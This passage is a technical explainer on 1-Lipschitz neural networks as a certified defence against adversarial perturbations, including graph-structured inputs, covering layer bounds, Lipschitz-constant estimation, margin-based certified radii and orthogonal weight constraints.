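# 1-Lipschitz neural networks as an attack-agnostic defence, and their use on linked graphs

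## Background: small changes, large errors, and defences that do not depend on the attack

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is one whose output never changes by more than its input does. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician who studied functions whose output can change only by a fixed multiple of the change in their input. In this case the multiple is 1. Designers build this property into every layer, so it holds however the input was changed. Researchers use such networks as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output.

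The best-known examples are pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes for each one. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a human eye, but the classifier labelled all the ones shown in the paper as "ostrich". Later networks have the same problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes it in much the same terms, with a panda as the illustration.

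Neural networks that take graphs as input have the same weakness. A graph consists of nodes joined in pairs by edges, such as accounts in a social network joined by friendships. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a graph neural network to count the separate pieces of a random graph, which had one, two or three of them. A simple walk through the graph gives the true count, so it is easy to check that an attack has not changed the right answer. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, one version of the network was right 93.2% of the time. Randomly adding and deleting edges without changing the true count lowered its accuracy to 78.7%. When a search algorithm chose the edges, accuracy fell to 39.9%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. In one case, the attack changed the network's answer by adding an edge between two nodes that were already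 four steps apart in the same piece, which could not affect the true count.

The gap between 78.7% and 39.9% is why random noise is a poor test. Harmful perturbations rarely occur by chance but take little computation to find, so a network can pass thousands of random trials and still fail immediately against an attacker who searches for them.

### Networks, norms and the Lipschitz constant

Each layer of a simple neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a table of numbers that training adjusts, and adds a bias vector. An activation function then transforms the result, usually one entry at a time. In symbols, layer *l* takes the vector h₍l−1₎, computes z₍l₎ = W₍l₎h₍l−1₎ + b₍l₎, and outputs h₍l₎ = f(z₍l₎). A common choice for *f* is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network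 predicts the class with the highest score.

Whether a change is "small" depends on the norm used to measure a vector's size. The 2-norm is ordinary length, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so the vector (3, −4) has 2-norm 5 and ∞-norm 4. Which of two changes is smaller can also depend on the norm. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels is a change of size 1 in the 2-norm and 0.01 in the ∞-norm, while adding 0.5 to a single pixel is a change of size 0.5 in both.

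The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in the 2-norm, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) sends the vector (1, 1) to (2, 0), so the vector's length grows from √2 to 2, a factor of √2, or about 1.41. This matrix stretches every vector by that factor, so its spectral norm is √2. In the ∞-norm, the same vector grows from 1 to 2. The largest possible factor in that norm is the matrix's largest row sum of absolute values, which is 2 here.

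Dividing every entry by √2 gives an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all Euclidean lengths and so has a spectral norm of exactly 1. Its ∞-norm is √2, so bounding a matrix by 1 in one norm does not guarantee the same bound in the other.

The Lipschitz constant extends this idea from matrices to functions of any kind. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function allows, in a stated norm. Formally, it is the smallest number L for which

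‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The function 3x + 7 has constant 3, since the 7 cancels in the subtraction. ReLU has constant 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because it gets steeper without limit. For a layer that multiplies by W and adds a fixed vector, the constant in the 2-norm is the spectral norm of W. Published values are not always right: Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, corrected the figure for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, from 1 to 1/4.

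A network is 1-Lipschitz when its Lipschitz constant L is at most one. Changing the input by 0.1 then changes the output by at most 0.1. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, because multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant.

### Graphs as inputs

A neural network takes numbers as input, so an adjacency matrix represents the graph as a table, with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. For three nodes connected in a line, the rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Adding an edge between the two end nodes changes two of the zeros to ones.

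A structural perturbation adds or removes whole edges, whereas a change to a picture can make a pixel only very slightly brighter. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Models on Multi-Graph Scenarios* (Zhang, 2023) represents each node by its row of the adjacency matrix. Adding one edge at a node moves its row by 1 in both the 2-norm and the ∞-norm. Adding nine edges moves it by 3 in the 2-norm but still only by 1 in the ∞-norm.

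Research on robustness often studies two tasks on graphs. Graph classification labels a whole graph, for instance a drug molecule by its function. Graph matching finds which nodes in two or more graphs stand for the same entity, such as one person's accounts in two social networks. A typical matching model learns from a set of known pairs, places the nodes of both graphs in a common space, and pairs the nodes that are closest together.

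In graph matching, an attacker has two graphs to alter. Zhang tested an attack on two graphs of autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the internet, with about 11,000 nodes each. A matching model called DGMC mismatched 34.7% of the test nodes on the unaltered graphs. Random changes to 5% of the edges raised this to 37.6%, while the same number of changes chosen by Zhang's attack raised it to 54.9%. The attack pushes nodes into crowded regions of their graphs, where many other nodes closely resemble them. This makes the correct match hard to identify, and is also meant to make the tampering hard to notice.

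An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data used to train it. On graphs the two often overlap, because a model often trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it will later classify. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, therefore retrained their models on the manipulated graph, and found that a few changes were enough to alter the classification of a chosen node. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in input, but only while the weights stay fixed. Training on poisoned data produces different weights, so the constant does not limit how far the new network's outputs differ from those of the original.

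### What "attack-agnostic" means

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers perturb the training inputs and train the network to label the perturbed versions correctly. Ideally they would use the worst perturbation of each input, but they can only approximate it with a particular attack, so the network learns to withstand the perturbations that attack finds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in defences such as input filters and detectors, in which someone shows that a new defence stops the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

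Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) write in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* that adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, have also exposed a "false sense of security" in research on graphs. Some defences had achieved little even before these attacks. Dai and colleagues tried dropping random edges during training, a technique related to adversarial training that needs little computation. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, this raised accuracy under their gradient-based attack only from 71.3% to 72.5%, compared with above 81% without an attack.

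An attack-agnostic defence has a guarantee that depends only on the size of the perturbation, not on how it was found. At an input x, it guarantees that the decision at x + δ is the same as the decision at x for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This covers any perturbation within this bound, whether it comes from gradients, genetic search, a faulty sensor, or an attack that nobody has invented yet. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Expressive 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks for Robust Multiple Graph Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, use the term in a similar sense when they criticise earlier defences for often covering only specific attacks on particular graph tasks.

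The guarantee covers only perturbations of size at most ε in the chosen norm, so even a crude attack falls outside it if its perturbation is slightly larger. It also does not make the prediction correct, since, as Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the protected neighbourhood. They also distinguish robustness from provable robustness. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, while a simple linear classifier has an exact proof that may cover only a tiny ε.

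### Four families of defence

| Approach | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A network that known attacks fool less often, with no guarantee | Computing attacks throughout training |
| Formal verification | A proof for a given network, input and ε; the network itself gets no sturdier | A search whose cost grows with the number of neurons |
| Randomized smoothing | A guarantee that holds with a chosen probability, for any underlying model | Many noisy evaluations for each prediction |
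| Lipschitz-bounded networks | A guarantee without a probability attached, from a single evaluation | Constraints on the weights, and training aimed at large gaps between scores |

Formal verification expresses the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints, which a solver then checks. For ordinary ReLU networks, the exact problem is NP-complete, so it is very hard in the worst case, and solving it is too slow for real-time use on all but small networks. Faster verifiers solve a relaxed problem, but may fail to confirm that a safe decision is safe. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote among the network's answers. A larger majority can guarantee that larger perturbations won't change the result, but higher confidence requires more copies.

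Brau and colleagues, who have helped to develop Lipschitz-bounded networks, conclude that these networks overcome the limitations of the other certified methods. Their comparison covers only whether a method makes a model more robust, whether it certifies the result, and at what stage it applies. It leaves out accuracy on unaltered inputs, the measure that a constraint on the weights is most likely to worsen.

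### From a chain of operators to exact constraints

These attacks were first studied as a security question. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers, including support vector machines and neural networks, by solving a minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a sequence of operators, each of which can amplify a change in its input, and calculated large upper bounds on the amplification for the layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Small enough bounds would rule out adversarial perturbations, but large bounds do not prove that they exist, because the layers need not all amplify the same change. They therefore suggested penalizing large bounds during training. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz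 regularity of deep neural networks*, credit their paper with the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant.

The idea remained a suggestion for some years, with no algorithm or experiment. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) supplied both. After each training step, its method applies a small correction that pulls the weight matrices towards orthogonality, so that their singular values stay close to one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best Parseval network was 55.4% accurate at a moderate level of adversarial noise, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary network. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images.

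Parseval networks were meant as a defence that does not depend on the attack, but those figures still measure accuracy under one known attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method. They do not give a perturbation size below which the decision cannot change. The attack also limited its perturbations in the ∞-norm, while the constraint on the weights was aimed at the 2-norm. The constraint itself was imperfect, because the correction leaves the matrices only close to orthogonal. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) also objected in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the analysis ignored batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales values and can itself amplify changes.

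Much of the later work has aimed to make the constraint exact. Some designs, such as BRONet (2025), compute each weight matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. LipNeXt (2026) instead uses a training algorithm that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every update, and its developers have scaled the approach to billion-parameter models. Nearly all of this work concerns images, but Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to learning on several graphs with a network they named ERNN. In that setting, a changed edge in one graph can disrupt the matching of nodes in another.

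## How bounds on single layers become a guarantee about the decision

Parseval networks, BRONet, LipNeXt and ERNN all constrain single layers, but an attacker only cares about the network's final decision. The composition rule combines the layer bounds into a limit on how far the network's output can move when the input moves by a given amount. The margin certificate then gives the distance the output must move before another class can score highest.

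### Following a perturbation through the layers

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, and we compare the network's outputs for x and x + δ after each layer. The first layer multiplies both inputs by the weight matrix W₁ and adds the same bias. The bias cancels when we subtract, leaving a difference of W₁δ, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖. The activation function then multiplies this length by at most its Lipschitz constant, c₁, so the two outputs of the first layer are at most c₁‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖ apart.

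The second layer receives this difference in place of δ and can enlarge it by at most c₂‖W₂‖. Repeating the argument for all k layers gives

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ c₁‖W₁‖ · c₂‖W₂‖ ··· cₖ‖Wₖ‖ · ‖δ‖.

The number in front of ‖δ‖ is the product bound. The derivation uses only the size of δ, so the bound is attack-agnostic. It also holds in any norm, as long as the same norm measures the vectors and the matrices throughout.

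The rule applies to any two functions in sequence, not just to layers of this form. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* contains a one-line proof, which writes the ratio of output change to input change as a product of two ratios:

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ / ‖x − x′‖ = ‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ × ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

The first ratio on the right is at most the constant of f, and the second is at most the constant of g. (If g(x) and g(x′) are equal, the output does not change at all and there is nothing to prove.)

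Small differences in the layers' norms have a large effect in a deep network because the norms multiply. Suppose a network has ten layers with ReLU activations, which have Lipschitz constant 1. If every weight matrix has spectral norm 2, the product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a perturbation of size 0.01 might move the output by as much as 10.24. If every matrix has norm 1, the bound is 1 and the output moves by at most 0.01. Norms of 1.1 already give a bound of 2.6. Norms of 0.9 give 0.35, which is safe but brings the scores of different inputs closer together, so the network has trouble telling them apart.

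Activation functions also affect the bound. Luo and colleagues give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so ten GELU layers would multiply the bound by 3.4 even if every weight matrix had norm 1. Batch normalization can increase the bound more. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number, γ/√(σ² + ε), where γ is a learned scale, σ² is the channel's variance in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these multipliers in absolute value. A channel with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a multiplier of about 10, which is enough to cancel the benefit of carefully constraining the weights.

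### Sums, branches and skip connections

Many networks split into branches and add or concatenate the results, or use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The table gives the bound for each operation in the 2-norm, where f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂.

| Operation | Bound on the constant | Bound if L₁ = L₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Composition, f(g(x)) | L₁L₂ | 1 |
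| Addition, f(x) + g(x) | L₁ + L₂ | 2 |
| Concatenation, (f(x), g(x)) | √(L₁² + L₂²) | 1.41 |
| Residual connection, x + f(x) | 1 + L₁ | 2 |
| Averaging, ½f(x) + ½g(x) | ½(L₁ + L₂) | 1 |

The rule for addition follows from the triangle inequality, since the size of the change in a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of the changes. The rule for concatenation follows from Pythagoras' theorem, applied to the changes in the two parts. A residual connection is a case of addition in which one of the functions returns x unchanged, so its constant is 1.

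Residual connections are therefore a problem for this kind of defence. Ten residual blocks in a row have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 even if the branch inside each block is 1-Lipschitz, the same as ten plain layers of norm 2. Averaging the two paths instead of adding them brings the bound back to 1 but halves the signal on each path.

Luo and colleagues extended these rules to any feedforward network with skip connections. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add up the products. The chain of ten residual blocks has two routes through each block, so there are 1,024 paths, each with a product of 1, and the bound is again 1,024. They also recommend cutting a network at the points through which every path must pass and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, which they describe as much tighter. This makes no difference for the chain, because its ten pieces have a bound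 of 2 each and the product is still 1,024. Cutting helps when the individual pieces can be bounded more tightly than by summing over paths.

Concatenation raises the bound only because both functions receive the same input. If they act on separate parts of the input, the constant of the combination is the larger of their two constants. For example, applying one 1-Lipschitz function separately to the features of every node in a graph gives a 1-Lipschitz function of all the features together. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that if the parts overlap and each input entry feeds into at most n of the functions, the constant of the combination is at most √n times the largest of their constants. A convolutional layer applies the same small matrix to every patch of an image, and with 3 × 3 patches a pixel can belong to nine of them. The layer's constant is therefore at most three times the spectral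 norm of that matrix.

### Why the product can be far too large

The product bound is never smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, but it can be much larger. For example, the diagonal matrices W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2) each have spectral norm 2, so the product of their norms is 4. But W₁ doubles the first entry and halves the second, and W₂ reverses both changes, so their product is the identity, whose constant is 1. The constant is still 1 with a ReLU layer between them, since doubling a number, applying ReLU and then halving the result is the same as applying ReLU alone.

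Repeating this pair five times gives a ten-layer network in which every matrix has norm 2. Its product bound is 1,024, but its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound describes the worst network with ten layers of norm 2, and a particular network's constant may be much smaller.

The gap arises because a matrix stretches by its full spectral norm in only some directions. W₁ stretches most along the first axis, and W₂ along the second. The product bound would be exact only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman examined this condition in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. A ReLU layer can help align these directions by zeroing some entries, but only to a limited extent.

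Virmaux and Scaman estimated how large this effect could be using an idealized network, in which each matrix stretches strongly in only one direction and these directions are random and unrelated from one layer to the next. In a wide layer, the best choice of entries to keep achieves an alignment of only 1/π, where perfect alignment is 1. Each activation layer therefore lowers the true constant by about a factor of π relative to the product bound. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product bound is too large by a factor of π⁴, or nearly 100. Real networks have several strong directions per layer, and training relates the layers to each other, so they treat this factor as the best improvement one can hope for, not a forecast.

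Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap in a small convolutional image classifier. With ordinary training, their bound was about 39.9 times the estimated true constant. When they trained the network to have a large margin relative to its bound, the factor was only 1.42. They estimated the true constant from the steepest slopes they could find and may have missed steeper ones, so both factors could be somewhat too high, but the difference between them is still very large. When the bound is part of the training objective, training lowers the bound itself and removes much of the gap.

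Combining layers before taking the norm can also help. In a trained network, a convolution followed by batch normalization is a single linear operation, so Tsuzuku and colleagues compute one norm for the pair instead of multiplying two. Combining the two diagonal matrices above in the same way would have shown that their product is the identity. Layers on either side of an activation function can't be combined like this, because together they no longer reduce to one matrix.

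### Why orthogonal layers make the bound tight

The two diagonal matrices can cancel because each stretches one direction and shrinks another. An orthogonal matrix preserves length in every direction, so it has no direction of greatest stretch that could be misaligned with the next layer's. The product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its spectral norm is 1, which equals the product of their individual norms.

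In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore regard orthogonal matrices as fundamental to 1-Lipschitz networks. They note that the product bound is often very loose, which leads to tiny certified radii, but that it can be tight when all the weights are orthogonal or nearly so. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm doesn't have the same effect. The two diagonal matrices would become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1), which together shrink every input to a quarter of its length, although their product bound is 1. The bound would still be valid, but the network would have only a quarter of the sensitivity that the bound allows, so its scores would be closer together than necessary.

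Real networks also have layers that change the number of entries in the vector, so their matrices are not square. Luo and colleagues distinguish two cases. A matrix that widens the vector preserves all lengths if its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. A matrix that narrows the vector must send some directions to zero, so it can preserve lengths only in the remaining ones. It does so if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. A series of such narrowing layers still has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, because the product of their matrices also has perpendicular rows of length 1.

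Narrowing and then widening can make the bound loose again. Suppose one layer keeps only the first of two entries, the next writes it into the second position of a new pair, and a third keeps only the first entry of that pair. All three have norm 1, but the output is always zero. Activation functions can also loosen the bound, since ReLU maps all negative values to zero and so removes any difference between them.

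### Estimating the constant of a trained network

Even the product bound requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is slow to compute exactly for large matrices, so it is usually approximated by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. With each round, the vector moves closer to the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the amount of stretching approaches the spectral norm. The method converges slowly if the two largest singular values are close together.

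Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early gives a value that is too small, so a certificate based on it overstates the guaranteed robustness. They point to Gram iteration, a related method that approaches the norm from above. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead add an allowance for the remaining error. With a single random starting vector, their theorem guarantees only about a 20% probability that the allowance is large enough. With 128 starting vectors, the chance of failure is below one in a trillion.

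The exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is much harder to find. Each ReLU either passes its input through (on) or outputs zero (off). For a fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a product of matrices, whose norm is easy to compute. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest norm over all the patterns that some input can produce. With 20 ReLUs there are about a million conceivable patterns, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Virmaux and Scaman proved that finding the constant is NP-hard even for a network with two weight matrices and a single layer of ReLUs. Luo and colleagues also cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computation, even a good approximation is infeasible to compute in the worst case.

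Estimators therefore compute a bound that is tighter than the product but not exact. Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip divides the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and, for each pair, looks for the on-off pattern that best aligns the two layers' strongest directions. It can try every pattern when a layer has up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers it uses a greedy search, which came within 1% of the best pattern wherever they could check. The greedy search may still miss the best pattern, and the result is then slightly too low to be a guaranteed bound.

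#### Semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces a different method, LipSDP, which replaces each activation function with an inequality the function always satisfies. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1. So if a neuron's input changes by z, its output changes by some s between 0 and z, and s(z − s) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the combination of these inequalities that proves the smallest possible bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

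The two diagonal matrices with a ReLU layer between them show how this works. Let the input change by (a, b). W₁ turns this into (2a, b/2). Call the changes after the ReLU layer s and t, so that s(2a − s) ≥ 0 and t(b/2 − t) ≥ 0. W₂ turns them into output changes of s/2 and 2t. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

(s/2)² + (2t)² = a² + b² − (a − s/2)² − (b − 2t)² − ½ · s(2a − s) − 8 · t(b/2 − t).

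The left side is the squared length of the output change, and a² + b² is the squared length of the input change. All four terms subtracted on the right are at least zero, so the output change is never longer than the input change. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, whereas the product bound gave 4.

The proof depends on the multipliers ½ and 8, one for each neuron. LipSDP finds such multipliers with semidefinite programming, a form of optimization in which the unknowns must keep all eigenvalues of a matrix on one side of zero. Using fewer multipliers takes less computation but gives a weaker bound. If both neurons in this example share one multiplier, the best provable constant is 2.125, about halfway between the loose bound and the exact one on a logarithmic scale.

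Fazlyab and colleagues reported bounds almost equal to the true Lipschitz constant for networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They also found that two robust training procedures lowered the constant significantly. The version of their method that needs the least computation has one multiplier per layer. The most detailed version adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons. They call this impractical for large networks.

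The pairwise version also relies on the false assumption that the outputs of two neurons never change more unequally than their inputs do. If the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and that of another rises from −1 to 0, both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. A bound derived this way may therefore be too low. Luo and colleagues present the method with individual multipliers only, which avoids the problem.

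Much of the computing time goes into one very large condition that covers all layers at once. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split it into an equivalent set of smaller conditions. This loses no accuracy, and the speedup grows with the depth of the network.

#### Local constants

A global Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, including ones that look nothing like real data. The steepest slope in the neighbourhood of an input is enough to certify the decision there. Many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a small neighbourhood, so Fast-Lip identifies the ones that could switch and assumes the worst case only for those. LipMIP computes the exact constant of a ReLU network within a region, in the 1-norm or ∞-norm, but Luo and colleagues describe such methods as limited to small networks. CLEVER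 samples slopes near the input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the maximum. It scales well and is often close, but the estimate is not a guarantee.

A local constant is valid only within the neighbourhood it was computed for, so a certified radius can never reach beyond that neighbourhood. It also has to be recomputed for every new input, whereas a global constant is computed only once.

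The gain from using a local constant may also be modest. In the ordinary classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the product bound was 39.9 times the true global constant, but replacing the true global constant with the local one would have enlarged the guarantee by a factor of only about 1.13. In the classifier with margin training, the same replacement would have enlarged it by about 2%. These figures come from one small network and from estimated constants, but they suggest that most of the slack came from multiplying the layers' bounds rather than from inputs far from the data.

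A designer who builds every layer to have constant 1 can skip the estimation altogether.

### From a bounded output to a certified radius

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the next highest, and a perturbation changes the decision only if it closes this gap. If the network ends with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the margin is computed from the scores before the softmax, since softmax does not change their order.

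Let L be a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the score of the top class by u and the score of some rival class by v. The gap between them then changes by u − v. For any two numbers,

(u − v)² = 2(u² + v²) − (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²),

so the gap changes by at most √2 · √(u² + v²). The quantity √(u² + v²) is the length of the change in these two scores, which cannot exceed the length of the change in all the scores together, and that is at most L‖δ‖. So no gap can shrink by more than √2 L‖δ‖. The rival with the smallest gap is the runner-up, whose gap is the margin. The top class therefore stays on top as long as

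‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L).

The right side is the certified radius. Computing it takes one ordinary evaluation of the network, a subtraction and a division.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network's two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4. The margin is 0.7, and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. No perturbation shorter than this can change the decision. In the worst case, the top score falls by 0.35 and the runner-up rises by 0.35, so both end at 2.75. This change in the output has length 0.35 × √2, again about 0.49. A network that outputs its two inputs as scores would reach this worst case, so improving the formula requires knowing more about the network than its Lipschitz constant L.

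With the same scores, the certified radius falls to about 0.12 when L = 4 and to about 0.0005 when L = 1,024. The formula contains only the bound, so a loose bound shrinks the radius as much as a steep network would. The two diagonal matrices would therefore lose three quarters of their certified radius, although applying both does not increase distances.

#### Sharper certificates from the last layer

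The factor √2 allows for the top score falling while the runner-up rises, but in some networks the two scores tend to move together. Each score in the last layer is a weighted sum of the same features, so the change in the gap between two scores depends on how much their weights differ. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give a second certificate, in which a perturbation δ shrinks the gap between the top class and a rival by at most L′‖w − w′‖ ‖δ‖. Here w and w′ are the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes, and L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the network up to that layer.

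Suppose L′ = 1 and the last layer has two rows, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their difference has length 0.63, so a margin of 0.7 gives a certified radius of about 1.11. The first certificate uses the spectral norm of the matrix, about 1.34, and gives a radius of only 0.37. The second certificate is never worse than the first, but it requires a separate calculation for each rival class, and the smallest result is the certified radius. If the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length √2 and the two certificates agree.

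Hu and colleagues similarly describe certification with many classes as a set of comparisons between two classes. When the sign of a single score f decides between two classes, the radius is |f(x)| / K, where K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. This formula has no factor of √2 because only one score can change.

#### Other norms

The argument carries over to other norms, with a different factor in place of √2. The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. For this norm, Luo and colleagues prove that the certified radius is the margin divided by (2^(1 − 1/p) × L), where L must be the Lipschitz constant in the same norm.

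| Norm | Certified radius | Radius for a margin of 0.7 and L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm (sum of absolute values) | margin / L | 0.70 |
| 2-norm | margin / (√2 L) | 0.49 |
| ∞-norm | margin / (2L) | 0.35 |

A bound in the 1-norm limits the sum of the sizes of the changes in the two scores, so the gap between them shrinks by at most that bound. In the ∞-norm, each score can change by the full bound, so the gap can shrink by twice as much.

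L depends on the norm, so the radii in the table do not describe the same network. A radius can be converted from one norm to another, but the result is often much smaller. Changing each of d inputs by ε produces a perturbation of length ε√d in the 2-norm, so a certified radius r in the 2-norm guarantees only r/√d in the ∞-norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 1.02 for images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which corresponds to a change of only 0.036 in every pixel. An earlier method by Kolter and Wong, designed for the ∞-norm, had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of the examples with the same network design, but it needed far more computation.

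#### How close the certificate comes to the real boundary

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two scores are equal. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since its perturbation crosses the boundary. If the two bounds are close, the certified radius is nearly as large as it can be.

In the ordinary classifier of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an attack called DeepFool needed was 0.97, about 80 times as long. Margin training raised the median certified radius to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation DeepFool had needed against the ordinary classifier. The perturbations that DeepFool found against the margin-trained network were typically only 1.72 times the certified radius.

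Part of the remaining gap would persist even with the exact Lipschitz constant, because the certificate assumes that the margin falls at the greatest possible rate all the way to the boundary, while in most places it falls more slowly. Brau and colleagues discuss classifiers designed to remove this part of the gap as well. For two classes and a single score, the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary if the score has a slope of exactly 1 everywhere along the shortest route there. The size of the score then gives the distance, and its sign gives the class.

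### Why a large margin needs a known constant

A large margin does not by itself show that a network is robust, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 turns scores of 3.1 and 2.4 into 310 and 240, and the margin grows from 0.7 to 70. Every decision stays the same, and an attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before. The Lipschitz constant also grows by a factor of 100, so the certified radius, which depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, does not change.

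Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two networks and one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One network is an ordinary ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers and residual connections, which has a margin of 10.2 on this image. The margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 when the image moves in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. The other network is 1-Lipschitz and has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

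A radius of 0.24 corresponds, by the formula above, to a margin of about 0.34 in the 1-Lipschitz network. This margin is about 30 times smaller than the ResNet's, but the 1-Lipschitz network's decision is guaranteed not to change within more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's does. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin can never fall faster than √2, or about 1.41, per unit of distance. The ResNet's margin falls at an average rate of about 146, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2, or about 103. These numbers come from one picture and may not be typical, but they show that a larger margin does not always mean a safer decision.

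Nearly every feedforward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers are the main exception), so in principle the certificate applies to ordinary networks too. But their constants are unknown, and the easily computed bound on them is usually so large that the resulting radius is useless. A better estimate gives only a limited improvement, because ordinary training does nothing to move the decision boundary away from the data.

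A small Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself either. A network that gives every class the same score has a constant of zero but no margin. Brau and colleagues note that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero, so developers train these networks with loss functions that enlarge the margins. To certify a radius of 0.5 with L = 1, the correct class's score must exceed every other score by more than 0.71. The standard measure for comparing these networks is certified accuracy, which at a radius of 0.5 is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

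## Keeping every weight matrix at norm one

Ordinary training doesn't keep a matrix's spectral norm at 1 or below, because each gradient step moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss. Designers can add a penalty to the loss that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, or build a formula into the layer that turns any set of numbers into a matrix within this limit. They can also change the optimizer so that every update leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

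For example, the matrix A with rows (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6) doubles the vector (1, 1) and multiplies (1, −1) by 1.2, so its singular values are 2 and 1.2.

### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks use the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Minimizing it fully after every training step would be slow and could undo much of what the step had achieved, so Cisse and colleagues take only one step towards the minimum:

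W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

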